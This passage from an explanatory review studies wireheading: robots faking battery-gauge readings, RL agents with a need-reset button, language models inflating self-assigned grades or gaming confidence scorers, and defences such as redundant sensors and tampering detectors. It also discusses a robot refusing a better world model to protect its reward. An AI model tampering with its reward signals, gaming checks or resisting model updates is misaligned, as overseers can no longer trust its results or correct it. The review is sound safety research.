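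Cohen's argument is persuasive for a general agent that often has to work out what a new task rewards. It is weaker for a robot that has one drive and has always used the same type of charger, because that robot rarely has to work out where its reward comes from. Robots built on language models may be an exception to this weakness. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that such models already have the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

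#### Learning to tamper by accident

A robot that keeps learning could also acquire a habit of tampering without planning it. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes between learning from reward and acting on what one has learned. After a training cut-off, an agent only acts, but an agent that learns continually does both at once. Suppose a loose connector makes a robot's battery gauge stick at 80 whenever the robot bumps into a wall. Each bump lowers the drive, so training strengthens whatever behavior led to the bump, and the robot may learn to run into walls when its battery is low.

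Turner addresses a similar worry by keeping the reward button away from the agent until the agent can foresee the effects of pressing it. A designer can't keep a battery gauge away from a robot in the same way, because the robot carries the gauge everywhere. Sealing the gauge or putting it on a separate circuit makes accidents less likely, but the robot can still reach it.

Many agents fall between a pure planner and a set of trained habits, because they judge complicated plans by a learned value function. According to *Reward Function Design*, training brings that function close to the true reward, but the two diverge in unfamiliar situations. Jamming the gauge is an unfamiliar plan the first time the robot thinks of it, so the value function could rate it too low and the robot would leave the gauge alone. If the robot tries it once anyway and keeps learning, the reward it receives raises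 that estimate.

An agent of Turner's type is less likely to tamper with its sensors, but it loses much of the stability that made internal goals attractive. This is because a desire to dock, unlike a goal defined over sensor readings, depends on the agent's world model.

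## What happens when agents and animals can satisfy a drive directly?

Arguments about tampering usually concern an ideal agent that finds the best plan for its goal. Real agents and animals learn by trial and error, so a shortcut worth very little can dominate their behaviour, and they may fail to use a valuable one. Researchers have tested this by giving simulated agents, language models and rats a way to satisfy a drive, or raise a reward signal, without doing what is normally required.

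### A button for every need

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in a small grid world called DoorKey. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps, and it sees only a seven-by-seven patch of squares. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, minus a time penalty of about 0.02 for a typical shortest route of 17 steps.

The agent also has three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each starts at 0.5 and grows slightly at every step, up to a maximum of 1. Seeing a view for the first time in an attempt lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking something up reduces the need to grasp to zero, and opening, closing or unlocking a door does the same for the need to open. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the fall in drive is a reward, which Metoyer adds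 to the reward for the task.

One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing, but in some runs it resets all three needs to zero. Taking it on the first step earns an immediate reward of 0.75. Everitt and colleagues would call this input tampering.

An agent can't get rich by pressing repeatedly. Suppose the needs grow by 1/160 per step, and the agent presses once and then again 16 steps later. In between, each need climbs to 0.1 and the drive to 3 × 0.1² = 0.03. That climb costs the agent 0.03 in negative rewards, and the press only pays it back. Over a whole attempt of T steps, with discount factor γ, collecting terms as in Keramati and Gutkin's theorem gives a total drive reward of

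D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_T₋₁) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T

The drive is never negative, so the total can't exceed the starting drive D₀, which is 0.75. Resetting the needs doesn't affect the proof, because it only sets the next drive to zero.

An agent that never reaches the goal therefore gets at most 0.75. To find out how much reaching the goal earns, Metoyer computed the shortest solution for 200 layouts and added a button press at the start and, where it helped, another just before the goal. Even on the worst layout, this earned 1.46. In a simplified version of the grid, the best use of the button raised a competent agent's total by only 0.012 when needs grew slowly and 0.048 when they grew faster.

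### What the agents learned

Metoyer trained 20 agents in each setting for two million steps each, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. In some runs, PPO also normalised the differences between actual and expected outcomes, rescaling them within each batch of experience. In the other task, KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball.

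| Task and setting | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, slow needs, normalised | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, slow needs, not normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, faster needs, normalised | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, faster needs, not normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, slow needs, normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey as a whole, 71 of 80 agents solved the task without the reset and 2 of 80 with it.

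The failed agents did not press the button compulsively. When needs grew slowly, they pressed it on 6 to 10 per cent of steps, less often than an agent choosing at random among seven actions would. Their overall behaviour was close to random. They picked up the key in most attempts but opened the door in only about one in six. Their needs still stayed low, and they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum drive reward. Their total reward was about 0.7, less than half of what they could have earned by solving the task.

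Metoyer's agents had more to gain from finding the goal but didn't learn to find it, so their failure was one of learning rather than incentive. Ring and Orseau's agents, in contrast, use the delusion box because it gives them the most reward.

One might suspect that the button merely removed the guidance that the needs provide. When the need to grasp is 0.5, picking up the key lowers the drive by about 0.25. If the agent has recently pressed the button and the need is 0.05, picking up the key lowers the drive by only 0.0025. But Metoyer also trained agents on the task reward alone, with no such guidance, and 11 of 20 solved DoorKey. With the slow needs and the button, 1 of 20 did. In KeyCorridor, all 20 agents trained on the task reward alone succeeded. The button must therefore have interfered with learning in some further way. (These comparisons use normalised runs. Without normalisation,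 the task reward alone produced no successes in DoorKey, so the button could not make things any worse.)

Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in 640 steps, which is enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the drive reward from the beginning. The drive can then teach it mostly when to press. The agent constantly receives small rewards for pressing but rarely reaches the goal, and normalisation may scale the reward for reaching it against all those small rewards. The training records fit this account. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents reached the goal at least once, half of them within about 27,000 steps. But of the 77 that reached it and ended up failing, only 7 had started to learn the task before they lost it.

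### Putting a price on the button

Metoyer then penalised the agents for each button press, using DoorKey with slow needs and normalisation. With a penalty of 0.01, 3 of 20 agents solved the task. With a penalty of 0.1, all 20 solved it, though they took longer to learn than agents with no button. With a penalty of 1, all 20 solved it and learned faster than at 0.1.

Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of 20 agents would succeed with a penalty of 0.1 per press. The penalty probably worked so well because an agent that presses 91 times loses 9.1 points, about twelve times the most it could earn by relieving its needs. Leaving the button alone is then the most valuable thing it can learn, and once it does, keys and doors become the main way to relieve its needs. At 0.01, the same agent loses only 0.91 points. Agents trained with that penalty cut their presses to about 27 per attempt, losing 0.27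 points, and most still failed.

The designer's software must detect tampering to penalise it. This is easy when tampering is one labelled action out of seven, but the software would not penalise a robot that found a new way to jam its battery gauge.

### Satisfaction without a body

Some agents without a reset learned a different bad habit, repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. In normalised DoorKey runs, this became more common as needs grew faster, and at a growth rate of 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 agents did it. The habit didn't help them either. At a still faster rate, agents with the habit averaged about −0.94 because they kept relieving one need while the other two stayed near their maximum. In KeyCorridor, the habit appeared early in training and almost always went away.

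Agents whose needs grew back learned no faster than agents whose needs stayed relieved. The benefit apparently came from rewarding the agent once for each step towards the goal, which a designer could do without any drive.

Metoyer's results cover two small tasks and one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings. One of those settings rewards varied behaviour, and changing it might matter a great deal for agents that end up acting almost at random. Metoyer also calculated the best plan by assuming that the agent can see the whole grid. Metoyer set most of the predictions before training and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed.

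A larger limitation is that the agents' needs are only numbers in a program, so an agent doesn't run down or break if they stay high. The experiment therefore can't show whether the prospect of a flat battery would deter tampering. It does weaken the case for bounded drives, which rests on how little an agent can gain by going to extremes. These agents had almost nothing to gain from the button, but having access to it still ruined their training.

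### Language models that mark their own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, study a case in which tampering really is the best policy. They assume that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, that one tampering action is always available and always produces a reward of 1, and that honest actions produce at most r on average, where r is less than 1. An agent that tampers for ever gets

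1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is the most that any agent could get. An agent that acts honestly once and does as well as possible afterwards gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Tampering is therefore better by at least 1 − r, however far ahead the agent looks. If honest work earns 0.8, each honest step costs the agent at least 0.2.

A jammed battery gauge fits these assumptions only while the robot has power. Metoyer's button doesn't fit them at all, because each press after the first only makes up for what the agent lost as its needs grew.

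Africa and Ting then built a situation that does fit. A language model answers a question and grades its own answer between 0 and 1, and that grade is its reward. They compared this with two other arrangements. In one, the reward is an outside score of the answer and the model gives no grade. In the other, the model grades itself but the reward is still the outside score. They trained two models with seven to eight billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on arithmetic, on judging whether film reviews were positive, and on summarising news articles in one sentence.

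When Llama's own grades for its summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 when an outside score set the reward. Accuracy here means how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary, so even a decent summary can score low.

The model's grade for its own summaries exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 when the grade had no effect. Control over the reward therefore explains about 0.37 of the gap, and the rest is ordinary overconfidence. The inflation was much smaller for film reviews, where an answer is plainly right or wrong. Models sometimes tampered and still did the task. Mistral, for example, inflated its grades in arithmetic but got about 75 per cent of the answers right.

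A self-assigned grade is an extreme case of an internal reading because the model can write any number. Most sensors are harder to fake. The experiment shows that within a few hundred rounds, models of this size learn to exploit a reading they can set freely, but it can't show how they would behave if tampering took several steps to work out.

### Confidence as a reward

A language model's confidence is harder to set at will because it comes from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. Like prediction error, it isn't an internal variable in the strict sense, and it has no setpoint. In these experiments, higher confidence always earns more reward.

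In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a three-billion-parameter model only for its *self-certainty*, which measures how far its next-word probabilities are from being equal for every word, averaged over an answer. They trained it on 7,500 mathematics problems without giving it the answers. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose from 54.4 to 61.2 per cent, compared with 63.6 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers. On a programming test, its score rose from 9.3 to 15.3 per cent, while the model trained on correct answers did not improve.

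Zhao and colleagues also tried using a fixed copy of the original model to score confidence. Although training couldn't change this copy, the model learned after about 100 updates to add a problem it had already solved to the end of each answer. The extra text was very predictable to the fixed copy, so these answers scored high, and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scoring copy changed along with the model.

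*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same self-certainty reward with two families of models on mathematics, science and graph problems, and performance collapsed in every setting. The paper also tested a majority-vote reward, which rewards a model for giving the answer it gives most often. This helped only models that had already had extra training in mathematics.

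He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested five such rewards and found that performance rose and then fell with each. Careful tuning only delayed the fall, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. How the models failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra word multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

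He and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple formula. Suppose a model gives its most common answer with probability p. If training fully optimises the majority-vote reward while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its previous version, the new probability is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

If e^(1/β) is 2 and p starts at 0.6, then p becomes 0.75, then 0.86, then 0.92. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using a related confidence reward, its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only three. On the other 22, it became surer of the answer it had started with.

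This type of training therefore works only while confidence is a good guide to correctness. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the original model must also give good solutions a reasonable probability. If both conditions hold, the reward strengthens knowledge the model already has.

#### Why more problems make it worse

He et al. found that training was stable with up to 128 problems but went wrong with 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes a reason. Some of a model's parameters affect only one problem, while others shift its answers to all problems at once, for example towards a particular number. Each of N problems gets only 1/N of the training, so the model takes longer to settle on separate answers as N grows. The shared parameters learn from every problem, so a small shared bias keeps growing at the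 same rate and has more time to take over. Eventually, the model gives the same answer to every problem and its self-assessed reward is perfect.

Ding's estimate of the number of problems at which this happens is

N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the size of the initial random bias, λ is the strength of the shared effect, and G is a number that gets smaller as the model's initial confidence rises. For problems with two possible answers, which the model initially favours 62 to 38, G is about 0.51 if it votes with three samples. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the limit is about 900 problems. Doubling λ lowers it to about 220.

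In a small neural network, removing the shared effect prevented the collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The theory was much less useful for forecasting, because predictions based on the network's initial state were right no more often than predicting collapse every time.

#### Damage and repair

The harm can spread beyond the training task. According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), models that collapsed after confidence training on mathematics also got worse at programming and general knowledge. Models that collapsed after majority-vote training did about as well on those other tests as before. They seem to have learned to put an agreed wrong answer in the final box, while their reasoning stayed mostly intact.

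Stopping training before performance declines preserves the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), majority-vote training roughly doubled performance at its best. On one set of problems, performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then declined. Testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers is enough to tell when to stop, but that is an outside check, which this type of training was supposed to make unnecessary. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) builds the outside check into the reward, scoring the model on whether its answer is correct and on how well its stated confidence matches the result. Models trained this way became more accurate and better at judging their own accuracy.

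An outside judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the agent. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that grade and store their own work, then reuse what they graded highly, so an inflated grade influences later work. Regrading the memories with a stronger model, or with a model from a different family, did not reliably fix the problem.

### Rats with electrodes

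Africa and Ting trace the word "wireheading" to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. Rats with electrodes implanted in the brain's pleasure centres compulsively stimulated themselves instead of pursuing natural rewards such as food.

A more recent experiment links self-stimulation to a specific natural reward. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* identified neurons that became active when rats met young rats. The rats would then stimulate those neurons themselves with no other rat present.

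Metoyer's agents can't collect more reward than their starting drive, because whatever earns a reward also lowers the drive that is left. This limit would not necessarily apply to a rat with an electrode. In Keramati and Gutkin's model of eating, reward depends on the animal's estimate of the effect, K̂, rather than the true effect, K. Suppose stimulation makes K̂ equal to 2 while K is zero. If drive is the square of the deficit, a rat that is 6 units short of food has a drive of 36. Each press earns a reward of 20 without reducing the deficit, so ten presses earn 200.

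It is uncertain whether electrodes work this way in the brain. But a robot would have the same weakness if its reward came from an estimate of how much each visit to the charger had helped and nothing corrected that estimate.

### Cocaine as a shortcut to a setpoint

Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* that cocaine quickly raises a real internal variable that the brain keeps near a setpoint, rather than faking a reading of it. They think this variable is probably the background level of dopamine in the striatum, or its effect on the neurons there. In their theory, a rat below its setpoint finds cocaine rewarding for the same reason that a hungry rat finds food rewarding.

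If they are right, the reading is accurate and the variable reaches its setpoint, but the drive no longer benefits the animal. The replaced processor had a similar problem, because its temperature goal stayed the same after that goal had become harmful.

Each dose also raises the setpoint slightly, and the setpoint falls slowly during abstinence. This explains why rats that can take cocaine for one hour a day keep their intake steady, while rats that can take it for six hours a day take more and more, until their intake is 200 per cent higher than that of the one-hour rats. In the theory, 23 hours without the drug are enough to undo the effect of one hour's use, but 18 hours aren't enough to undo the effect of six.

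A rat also has to take more of the drug to maintain a higher setpoint, because the body removes a fixed fraction of the drug in a given time. If the body removes a tenth every few minutes, the rat has to replace 1 unit in that time to stay at a level of 10, and 2 units to stay at 20.

Here the setpoint moves away from the animal's current state, whereas a robot that tampers with its setpoint would move it closer to the robot's current state. The shortcut works less well the more the animal uses it, which never happened with Metoyer's button.

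Keramati and colleagues tested their theory against earlier ones by secretly reducing the dose. Suppose the setpoint is 80 and a dose adds 8 units. A rat that tries to stay as close to 80 as possible should take a dose at about 76, which brings it to 84. If the dose shrinks to 1 unit, the rat will still wait until 76, but it will reach only 77 and press several more times in quick succession. Earlier theories, which held that rats take a dose as soon as they drop below a fixed level, predicted no such burst. When the researchers cut the dose to an eighth for 21 rats, the first two waits between doses were shorter than later ones, as the new theory predicted.

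The theory also fits data on punishment. When researchers paired cocaine with electric shocks, both groups of rats took less of the drug. Once the shocks ended, the six-hour rats returned to their old rate within 45 minutes, while the one-hour rats were still taking less after three sessions. A rat with a higher setpoint has a larger deficit, so it is more likely to try the lever again and discover that the shocks have stopped.

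These results support the idea that rats regulate something when they take cocaine. The evidence that the setpoint moves is less direct, because the researchers inferred the shift from behaviour rather than measuring it.

### When something better is available

In most experiments where rats can give themselves a drug, their only alternative is to do nothing. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* points out that most animals turn away from drugs when they have other options. In the best-known example, *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (Lenoir and colleagues, 2007), rats chose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94 per cent preferred the sweet water. The preference held at larger doses of cocaine and in rats with a history of escalating use. Some rats strongly preferred the cocaine lever at first but later switched.

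In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, the researchers gradually raised the number of presses 11 rats had to make for sweet water, up to 16 times the number for cocaine, until the rats switched from preferring the water to preferring cocaine.

The rats in these experiments seem to have been choosing the sweet taste, since Lenoir and colleagues found the same preference with sugar as with saccharin. Saccharin has no calories, so choosing it doesn't show that rats prefer meeting a real need to getting a false signal that it has been met.

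Company is a better test because it isn't a substitute for something else. *What does a dollar mean to you?* describes work by Venniro and colleagues in which rats could choose between a drug and time with another rat. Every rat chose company every time, unless the company came after a long delay or with a punishment. *Friend of the Devil* reviews experiments in which rats that had preferred a place they associated with cocaine came to prefer one they associated with company. According to *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors*, good company protects even rats with long experience of drugs, while isolation and defeat by other rats generally increase later drug use.

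Africa and Ting's proof doesn't cover these rats, because it assumes that the shortcut is more rewarding than anything else, and for most of the rats cocaine wasn't. A direct way to satisfy a drive therefore need not dominate an animal's behavior, even when the animal has used it heavily. But the alternative has to be good, come soon, and take little effort to get.

Like Lenoir's rats, Metoyer's agents had a better alternative, but almost none of them took it. The most obvious difference is that the agents' alternative was harder to find. The rats had tried both options many times and could get sweet water with a few presses. An agent in DoorKey needed about 17 correct steps in a row before it learned that the goal had any value. This comparison can't establish the cause, since rats and PPO agents differ in many other ways and cocaine, unlike the agents' button, doesn't reset every need.

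A direct test would be to train agents in DoorKey without the button, then add the button once they can solve the task reliably. If they pressed it once or twice and went on fetching the key, the original failure would be mainly due to poor exploration. If they drifted back towards random behaviour, knowing about a better reward would not be enough to protect them.

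## Can one design avoid both problems?

No single goal can need no translation and also give no reward for faking. Suppose a robot's setpoint is a charge of 80 per cent. Under a world model M, a goal over the gauge reading g gives a plan π the value

V(π, M) = −Σ_g P(g | π, M) · (g − 80)²

and a goal over the charge itself gives it the value

V(π, M) = −Σₛ P(s | π, M) · (c_M(s) − 80)²

Here s is a state of the world as M describes it, and c_M(s) is the charge in that state. The reading formula uses the model only for predictions, but the charge formula also uses its rule c_M for finding the charge, so a new model needs a new rule. One way to build that rule is with de Blanc's translation map φ, which takes the new model's states to the old model's.

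Now suppose the charge is 30 and the robot can jam its gauge at 80. The reading goal gives jamming a value of 0, the best possible. The charge goal gives it −2,500, the same as doing nothing. The charge goal can assign this lower value only because it uses something besides the reading.

The cost of using the model appears when a technician replaces the battery with a hydrogen tank and a fuel cell. The full battery held 500 watt-hours, and the robot used 50 watts. The full tank holds 2,000 watt-hours, and the heavier robot uses 100 watts. The tank stores no charge, so "keep the charge near 80 per cent" needs a new meaning:

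| What the old goal could have meant | Target for the new tank | If the tank is 40 per cent full |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the store 80 per cent full | 80 per cent | The robot has half of what it needs |
| Keep 400 watt-hours in reserve | 20 per cent | It has twice what it needs |
| Keep enough for 8 hours of work | 40 per cent | It is exactly on target |

This question doesn't arise if the goal is defined over the reading. If the tank's gauge uses the same input, the robot aims for 80 per cent, whether or not that suits the tank. If the goal is defined over the charge, the question has to be answered, and the robot shouldn't choose an answer by comparing the drives that each definition would produce. A robot that did so with the tank 40 per cent full would pick "8 hours of work" because that definition brings its drive to zero without any refuelling.

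### Scoring the charge the agent infers

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes computing utility in two steps. The agent infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then uses that model to score the states it is probably in. Hibbard tests the idea on two small examples in which the agent can overwrite its own observations, as it can with Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

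In one example, a variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random new one. The agent scores a point each time it predicts the next value correctly. If it observes the variable, it can be right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875 points per step. If it fakes its observations, it can only guess and averages 0.5, so it doesn't fake them.

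A robot with a charge goal has a similar reason to keep its gauge honest, because it needs the gauge to control its charge. But the designer has to score every charge the robot considers possible, not just its best estimate. The expected squared deviation is

(estimate − 80)² + variance

where the variance measures the robot's uncertainty. Without that term, the robot does better by covering its gauge. It can recharge on a schedule that keeps its estimate at exactly 80, for a drive of zero, while its actual charge typically strays 15 points from the setpoint. With the variance included, the same plan has a drive of 15² = 225.

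Hibbard offers examples but no proof for a broad class of agents. He notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, and the description may match nothing in that model or several things. For example, "whatever falls when the motors run and rises at the charger" fits the charge, the voltage and the gauge's output. Hibbard thinks designers know enough about the physical world to write better descriptions, but accepts that what a description matches may change as the agent keeps learning.

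### What happens to the inferred charge when the model changes?

Everitt and colleagues analyse rewards based on the agent's *belief state*, the numbers its model uses to summarise what it has done and seen. One model might record 90 per cent confidence in state 1 and 10 per cent in state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If one model replaces the other but the reward function stays the same, the agent's preferences reverse even though nothing in the world has changed.

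An agent may have a reason to keep its old model if it foresees that its reward function won't be able to read a new one. A robot might refuse a better map of the building because its reward function could no longer find the battery charge in it. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plans as if its model will never change, which removes the reason to resist. But someone still has to make sure the reward function can read the new model.

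They point out that a belief state contains no information beyond the history of actions and observations. The robot could therefore plan with the new model and keep the old one, M₀, only to estimate the charge from that history. The goal then needs no translation, because M₀ can interpret any sequence of actions and readings. But the robot can exploit whatever M₀ leaves out. If M₀ doesn't include the gauge's wiring, the robot can short two pins, and M₀ will treat the resulting reading of 80 as genuine. *Stable Pointers to Value II*, an essay on specifying goals about the world, raises this concern about any classifier that stays fixed while the rest of the system learns.

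The essay also considers relearning the goal each time the model changes. Suppose a technician has measured the charge 1,000 times with a separate meter. Whenever the robot adopts a new model, it searches that model for the quantity that best fits those measurements. This resembles how the predictors in Byrnes's account of the brain attach an innate signal to new concepts.

The weakness is that the rule "what the technician's meter showed on those occasions" always fits the examples at least as well as "the charge" does. More examples don't help, since the wrong rule fits those too. The essay suggests asking people to judge imaginary cases in which nobody takes a measurement, such as a full battery on an abandoned robot. People would then have to understand the new model well enough to judge its cases, and the essay treats explaining such models as a hard problem in itself.

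### Several gauges that check one another

*On Redundant Observability* (2018) gives exact limits on detecting and correcting faked sensors in linear systems, where each new state is a weighted sum of the previous state and the inputs. If the state can still be worked out after removing any 2q sensors, the system can detect up to 2q faked sensors and correct up to q. Suppose a robot has five gauges, and any one of them is enough to work out the charge. Any four can then be removed, so 2q is 4. The robot's software can correct up to two faked gauges and detect up to four, but five consistent fakes can go undetected.

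Other methods tolerate attacks on more than half of the sensors. According to *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023), research that estimates a single value for the state usually assumes that an attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. The paper's own method produces a range that contains the true state, even if all but one of the sensors are faked. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes two methods that can recover the exact state with more than half of the sensors under attack, if certain conditions hold.

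The 2023 method assumes that the attacker has limited resources and can't reach every sensor, which is doubtful for a robot that carries all its gauges with it. These methods also need equations that relate the sensors to the state, and replacing the battery changes those equations.

Extra gauges also take more effort to fake. In the earlier 30-step example, jamming the gauge and recharging by the clock saved 177 points at a 1 per cent risk of failure per step. If faking each gauge takes effort worth 50 points, the designer needs at least four gauges to deter the robot. If the robot learns to time its recharging so well that the risk falls to 0.01 per cent, tampering saves about 595 points, and the designer needs at least twelve.

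A battery gauge outside the robot may be more useful than another one on it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) points out that an ordinary agent sees only the reward of the state it is in, so it can't check that reward from other states. If the agent also receives evidence about a state while it is in other states, it can compare the reports and learn the true reward, as long as the corruption is limited. A robot's designer could get a similar check by having every charging dock measure the battery.

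#### Checking how a reading came about

Everitt and Hutter propose another way to detect tampering. Their agent treats its reward as evidence about which states are good. For each action, it compares the rewards it expects to observe with the rewards its beliefs about good states imply, and it considers only actions for which the two predictions match. Suppose a chess agent can't yet tell which positions are winning, so it gives a reward of 1 a probability of one in three in some position. If it predicts a reward of 1 with near certainty after altering its sensor, the predictions don't match and it rules out that action.

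Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent plans for good states rather than for high observed rewards. The designer must supply initial beliefs about what is good that are consistent with the agent's predictions of reward, but doesn't have to list the forbidden actions. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to supply such beliefs reliably. The beliefs are also about states in the agent's model, so they must be translated when the model changes.

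*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), starts from a model that can predict that someone will tamper with a camera, even though the picture will look fine. The problem is to train the model to report the tampering. ARC connects this with mapping an AI's model of the world to a human's, which is again a translation problem. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests finding the normal explanation for a good reading and testing whether each new good reading has the same explanation. A battery reading normally rises because current flows in from a charger, so a rise caused by two pins touching would have a different explanation. But the test could also flag a rise caused by an unfamiliar type of charger.

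Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied faked measurements in language models in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built four text datasets in which several measurements can all indicate success even though the desired outcome didn't occur. They trained detectors using a smaller set of examples known to be free of tampering, and concluded that the techniques had significant room for improvement.

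### Putting the gauge out of reach

A manufacturer could seal the gauge inside the battery pack and have it sign each reading cryptographically. The robot then can't alter a reading on its way to the reward program, but it may still make the gauge give wrong readings, for example by heating the pack. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

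Another barrier is a penalty for tampering. In Metoyer's runs, a penalty made the agents return to the task every time, but the software could recognise each tampering action.

Barriers also interfere with legitimate repairs, since a robot that can't reach its gauge has to wait for a technician to recalibrate it. That wait is acceptable for a delivery robot in a hospital, but it is a serious drawback for a spacecraft, which technicians usually can't reach.

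### Values learned before tampering is possible

An agent could refuse to tamper because of what it values now, like the people in Byrnes's example who avoid addictive drugs. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard says he avoids methamphetamine for this reason. His model of the world predicts that addiction would stop him from valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, and he judges that outcome by his present motives.

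An essay on the website Reducing Suffering applies the same reasoning to an AI that could rewrite its program to report the maximum reward. The AI judges this change by its present values and declines, because it foresees that it would stop pursuing its goals. The author calls the argument speculative and mentions having heard of real AI systems that did wirehead.

Hibbard proves that an agent able to replace its own decision rule will never do so if it discounts the future at a constant rate, switches only for a strict improvement, and runs a program that nothing in its environment can read or change.

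None of this helps if the robot currently values the gauge reading, since jamming the gauge would satisfy that value. The robot has to value charge before it learns how to fake the reading, and ordinary training can't ensure this because the charge and the reading rise and fall together. A designer could separate them by having a technician set the gauge 20 points too high or too low in some training sessions and reward the robot according to a separate meter. The robot would then do better by looking for other signs of a low battery. It might still come to value the technician's meter instead of the charge, as in the relearning scheme.

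Another difficulty is deciding when the robot should learn from its gauge. If it learns continuously, one accidental success at faking a reading can start to change its values. Freezing the values prevents this, but then they can't adapt to a new ontology or battery. A designer could allow changes only during maintenance, after a technician has checked the gauge.

### Running on the variable itself

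A robot can depend on its battery charge without measuring it. If its motors slow down as the battery drains, it delivers fewer parcels. Rewarding deliveries therefore gives the robot a reason to recharge, with no battery reading to fake. The closest tested example is the network built by Man and colleagues, which regulates its own learning rate, but the network had no opportunity to tamper in that experiment.

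This dependence remains after many hardware changes. If a fuel cell replaces the battery, the motors still slow down when power runs short, and nobody has to redefine charge.

However, keeping the battery charged is now only a subgoal, so the robot has no reason to keep a reserve beyond what its deliveries require. It may also find a way to fake the deliveries. Some batteries hold a nearly steady voltage until they are almost empty, so the motors may slow down too late for the robot to reach a charger. If the designer adds an earlier warning, the robot again has a gauge that it could tamper with.

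Candia-Rivera describes an intermediate arrangement, in which an internal signal changes how the agent chooses actions without being something it tries to maximise. The probability of an action is proportional to

e^(Q/τ)

where Q is the action's expected value and τ depends on the agent's internal state. Suppose a robot has two actions, with values of 2 and 1. It picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time when τ is 1, and 98 per cent when τ is 0.25. A robot with a low battery could use a lower τ and take fewer chances.

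Faking such a signal earns no reward directly, but it may still help the agent get more reward. If a robot has to slow down whenever its thermometer shows a high temperature, it can deliver more parcels by cooling the thermometer and letting the motor overheat.

### Are a few bodily variables easier to translate?

There are good reasons to think one design can avoid both problems. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires the two models to agree only about the observations that define the quantity. For example, a robot's old and new models could put the charger in different places but make the same predictions about two battery gauges. If the theorem's other conditions also hold, it guarantees that the new model contains the old notion of charge.

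Those conditions favour a robot with several good gauges, each of which is enough to determine the charge on its own. But if cold weather makes all the gauges read low, their readings share a cause other than charge, and the guarantee fails unless the effect is small.

Coarse goals should translate more reliably than precise ones, because the theorem allows for small errors. Suppose the robot only needs to know whether its charge is above 20 per cent, both answers are equally likely, and the gauge is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The reading then reduces the robot's uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.08 bits. If the robot instead needs the exact percentage and the gauge could be off by up to two points either way, five values remain possible. If those values are equally likely, about 2.3 bits of uncertainty remain.

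The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't supply it. An engineer can use a trusted meter to search for charge in the new model, but there is no meter for most of what a complete world model contains.

This advantage depends on the gauges staying unchanged and accurate while someone works out the translation. If a robot has already jammed its gauges, the new definition of charge would be based on false readings. The advantage is also lost with the hydrogen tank, because its gauge measures something new. Finally, the designer's goal must involve only a few bodily variables, since translating "charge" correctly doesn't help with a goal such as keeping patients safe.

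### Combining the remedies

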